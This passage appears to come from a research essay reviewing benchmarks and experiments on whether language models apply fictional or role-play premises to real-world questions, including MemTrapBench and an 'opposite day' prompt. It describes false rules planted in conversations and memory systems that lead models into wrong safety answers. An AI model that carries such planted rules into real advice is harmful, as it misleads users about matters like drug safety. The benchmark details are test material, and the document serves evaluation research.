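Models may handle an obvious story better than a pretense they take part in. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers using the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They then checked how the classifier labeled answers after different kinds of conversation.

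The classifications hardly changed after a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. They shifted somewhat more after a story in which a language model also named Gemma became conscious. The classifications of answers about chakras reversed after a role-play in which the assistant praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

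The story results are encouraging, but they concern Gemma's internal activity rather than the answers it would give. Gemma also already had plenty of evidence that nobody lives inside the sun, so the results do not show what would happen with a plausible detail that was new to it.

The role-play results are also hard to interpret, because a user who asks about chakras in the middle of a role-play may want an answer in character. In another experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Accuracy fell from 99% to 12%, but a model that gave wrong answers was doing what the user asked. To show that a model has answered about the fiction when asked about the real world, researchers have to make clear that the user has left the pretense.

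In 200 of the test cases in *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a long conversation establishes a false rule, and the user then asks a practical question about the real world. In one example, the rule is that "teratogenic effects", which are really birth defects, mean "enhanced developmental plasticity". The user later asks whether such effects are reassuring in a drug. Human annotators checked that the final question, read by itself, made the change of context clear.

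With the whole conversation in the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's average score on these cases fell from 95.9 to 81.9, and the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 91.2 to 65.8. The scores also cover format, relevance and efficiency, so they are not error rates. They also combine two kinds of case. In some, the user introduces the rule as part of a game or simulation, and the assistant agrees that it applies only there. In others, the user presents it as, for example, a new industry specification. Accepting a false specification as true is a different mistake from applying a game's rule outside the game.

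Gemini's scores fell further, to between 56 and 70, when it used one of four memory systems that store and retrieve parts of a conversation. One possible reason is that such a system may keep the rule but lose the information that it belonged to a game.

Wang and colleagues added an instruction to consider whether remembered information still applied to the current task. In a sample of 200 cases from the whole benchmark, the instruction raised Gemini's score with the full conversation by 11.8 points and Qwen's by 4.2.

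### Whether tests would penalize a good answer

Some models already attribute claims to their source without any special training. Sutradhar and Roger put false claims in the instructions to an unmodified Qwen3-8B, a small model. In one set of tests, it went along with the claim in 30% of its responses, and in nearly three quarters of those it named the prompt as the source. On several other tests, it almost always named the source when it followed the claim. These figures include attributions in the model's reasoning, which a user may never see, and the claims were bare statements rather than parts of a story.

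Sutradhar and Roger counted these attributions as failures because they wanted the model to treat the claims as its own knowledge. That makes sense for their purpose, but someone who wanted a trustworthy assistant would count the same responses as successes.

Ahdritz and Kleiman's test would count a warranted export as an error, because they classify fiction as "objectively untrustworthy" and say that a helpful assistant should "categorically ignore" such sources. By that rule, a model that learned the date of the Fabians' split from Byatt would be hallucinating, even though the date is correct and a human reader with the same evidence would be entitled to believe it. The question-answering tasks allow only a bare answer or "I don't know", so a model can't attribute the date to the novel. It could do so in the summary task, but the scoring rule would still penalize it for including the date.

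This hardly affects their results, because they made up everything the questions were about, so no answer taken from a story could have been true of the real world. But a developer who trained a model to score well on the test might teach it to ignore what it reads in Byatt and Achebe as well as in anonymous fan fiction. Wang and colleagues' cases avoid this problem because the false rules contradict basic safety knowledge, so no careful reader would believe them outside the story.

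*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* uses the opposite rule to score its test of premises. One prompt states that George Washington lives in India, and a model makes an error if it answers from its own knowledge instead of the premise. This rule is compatible with Ahdritz and Kleiman's because the user is asking about the premise, not the world. A model has to pass both kinds of test, so it can't always trust the prompt or always distrust it.

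*FutureBench* (2026) includes instructions that come close to a policy of distrust. They tell a model that its own knowledge takes precedence and that any context that contradicts it is probably wrong. This would protect the user who asks about foxglove, but a model that applied it to the supposition about Caesar would reject the date it was meant to use. The instructions do let a model use the context cautiously when it has no prior knowledge, so it could take Byatt's date for the split. But they also require it to output only the final answer, so it couldn't tell the user that the date came from a novel.

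A fairer test would put the same claim in a researched historical novel, a fantasy and a bare supposition, then ask whether it is true in each setting and whether it is true in reality. Some of the claims should be true but too obscure or recent for the model to have encountered elsewhere. Graders could check whether the model answered about the setting or reality as asked, expressed less confidence when the source was less reliable, and identified when its source was fiction. They should not grade only on whether the answer was true, because a model that accepted every claim in a novel would sometimes be right.
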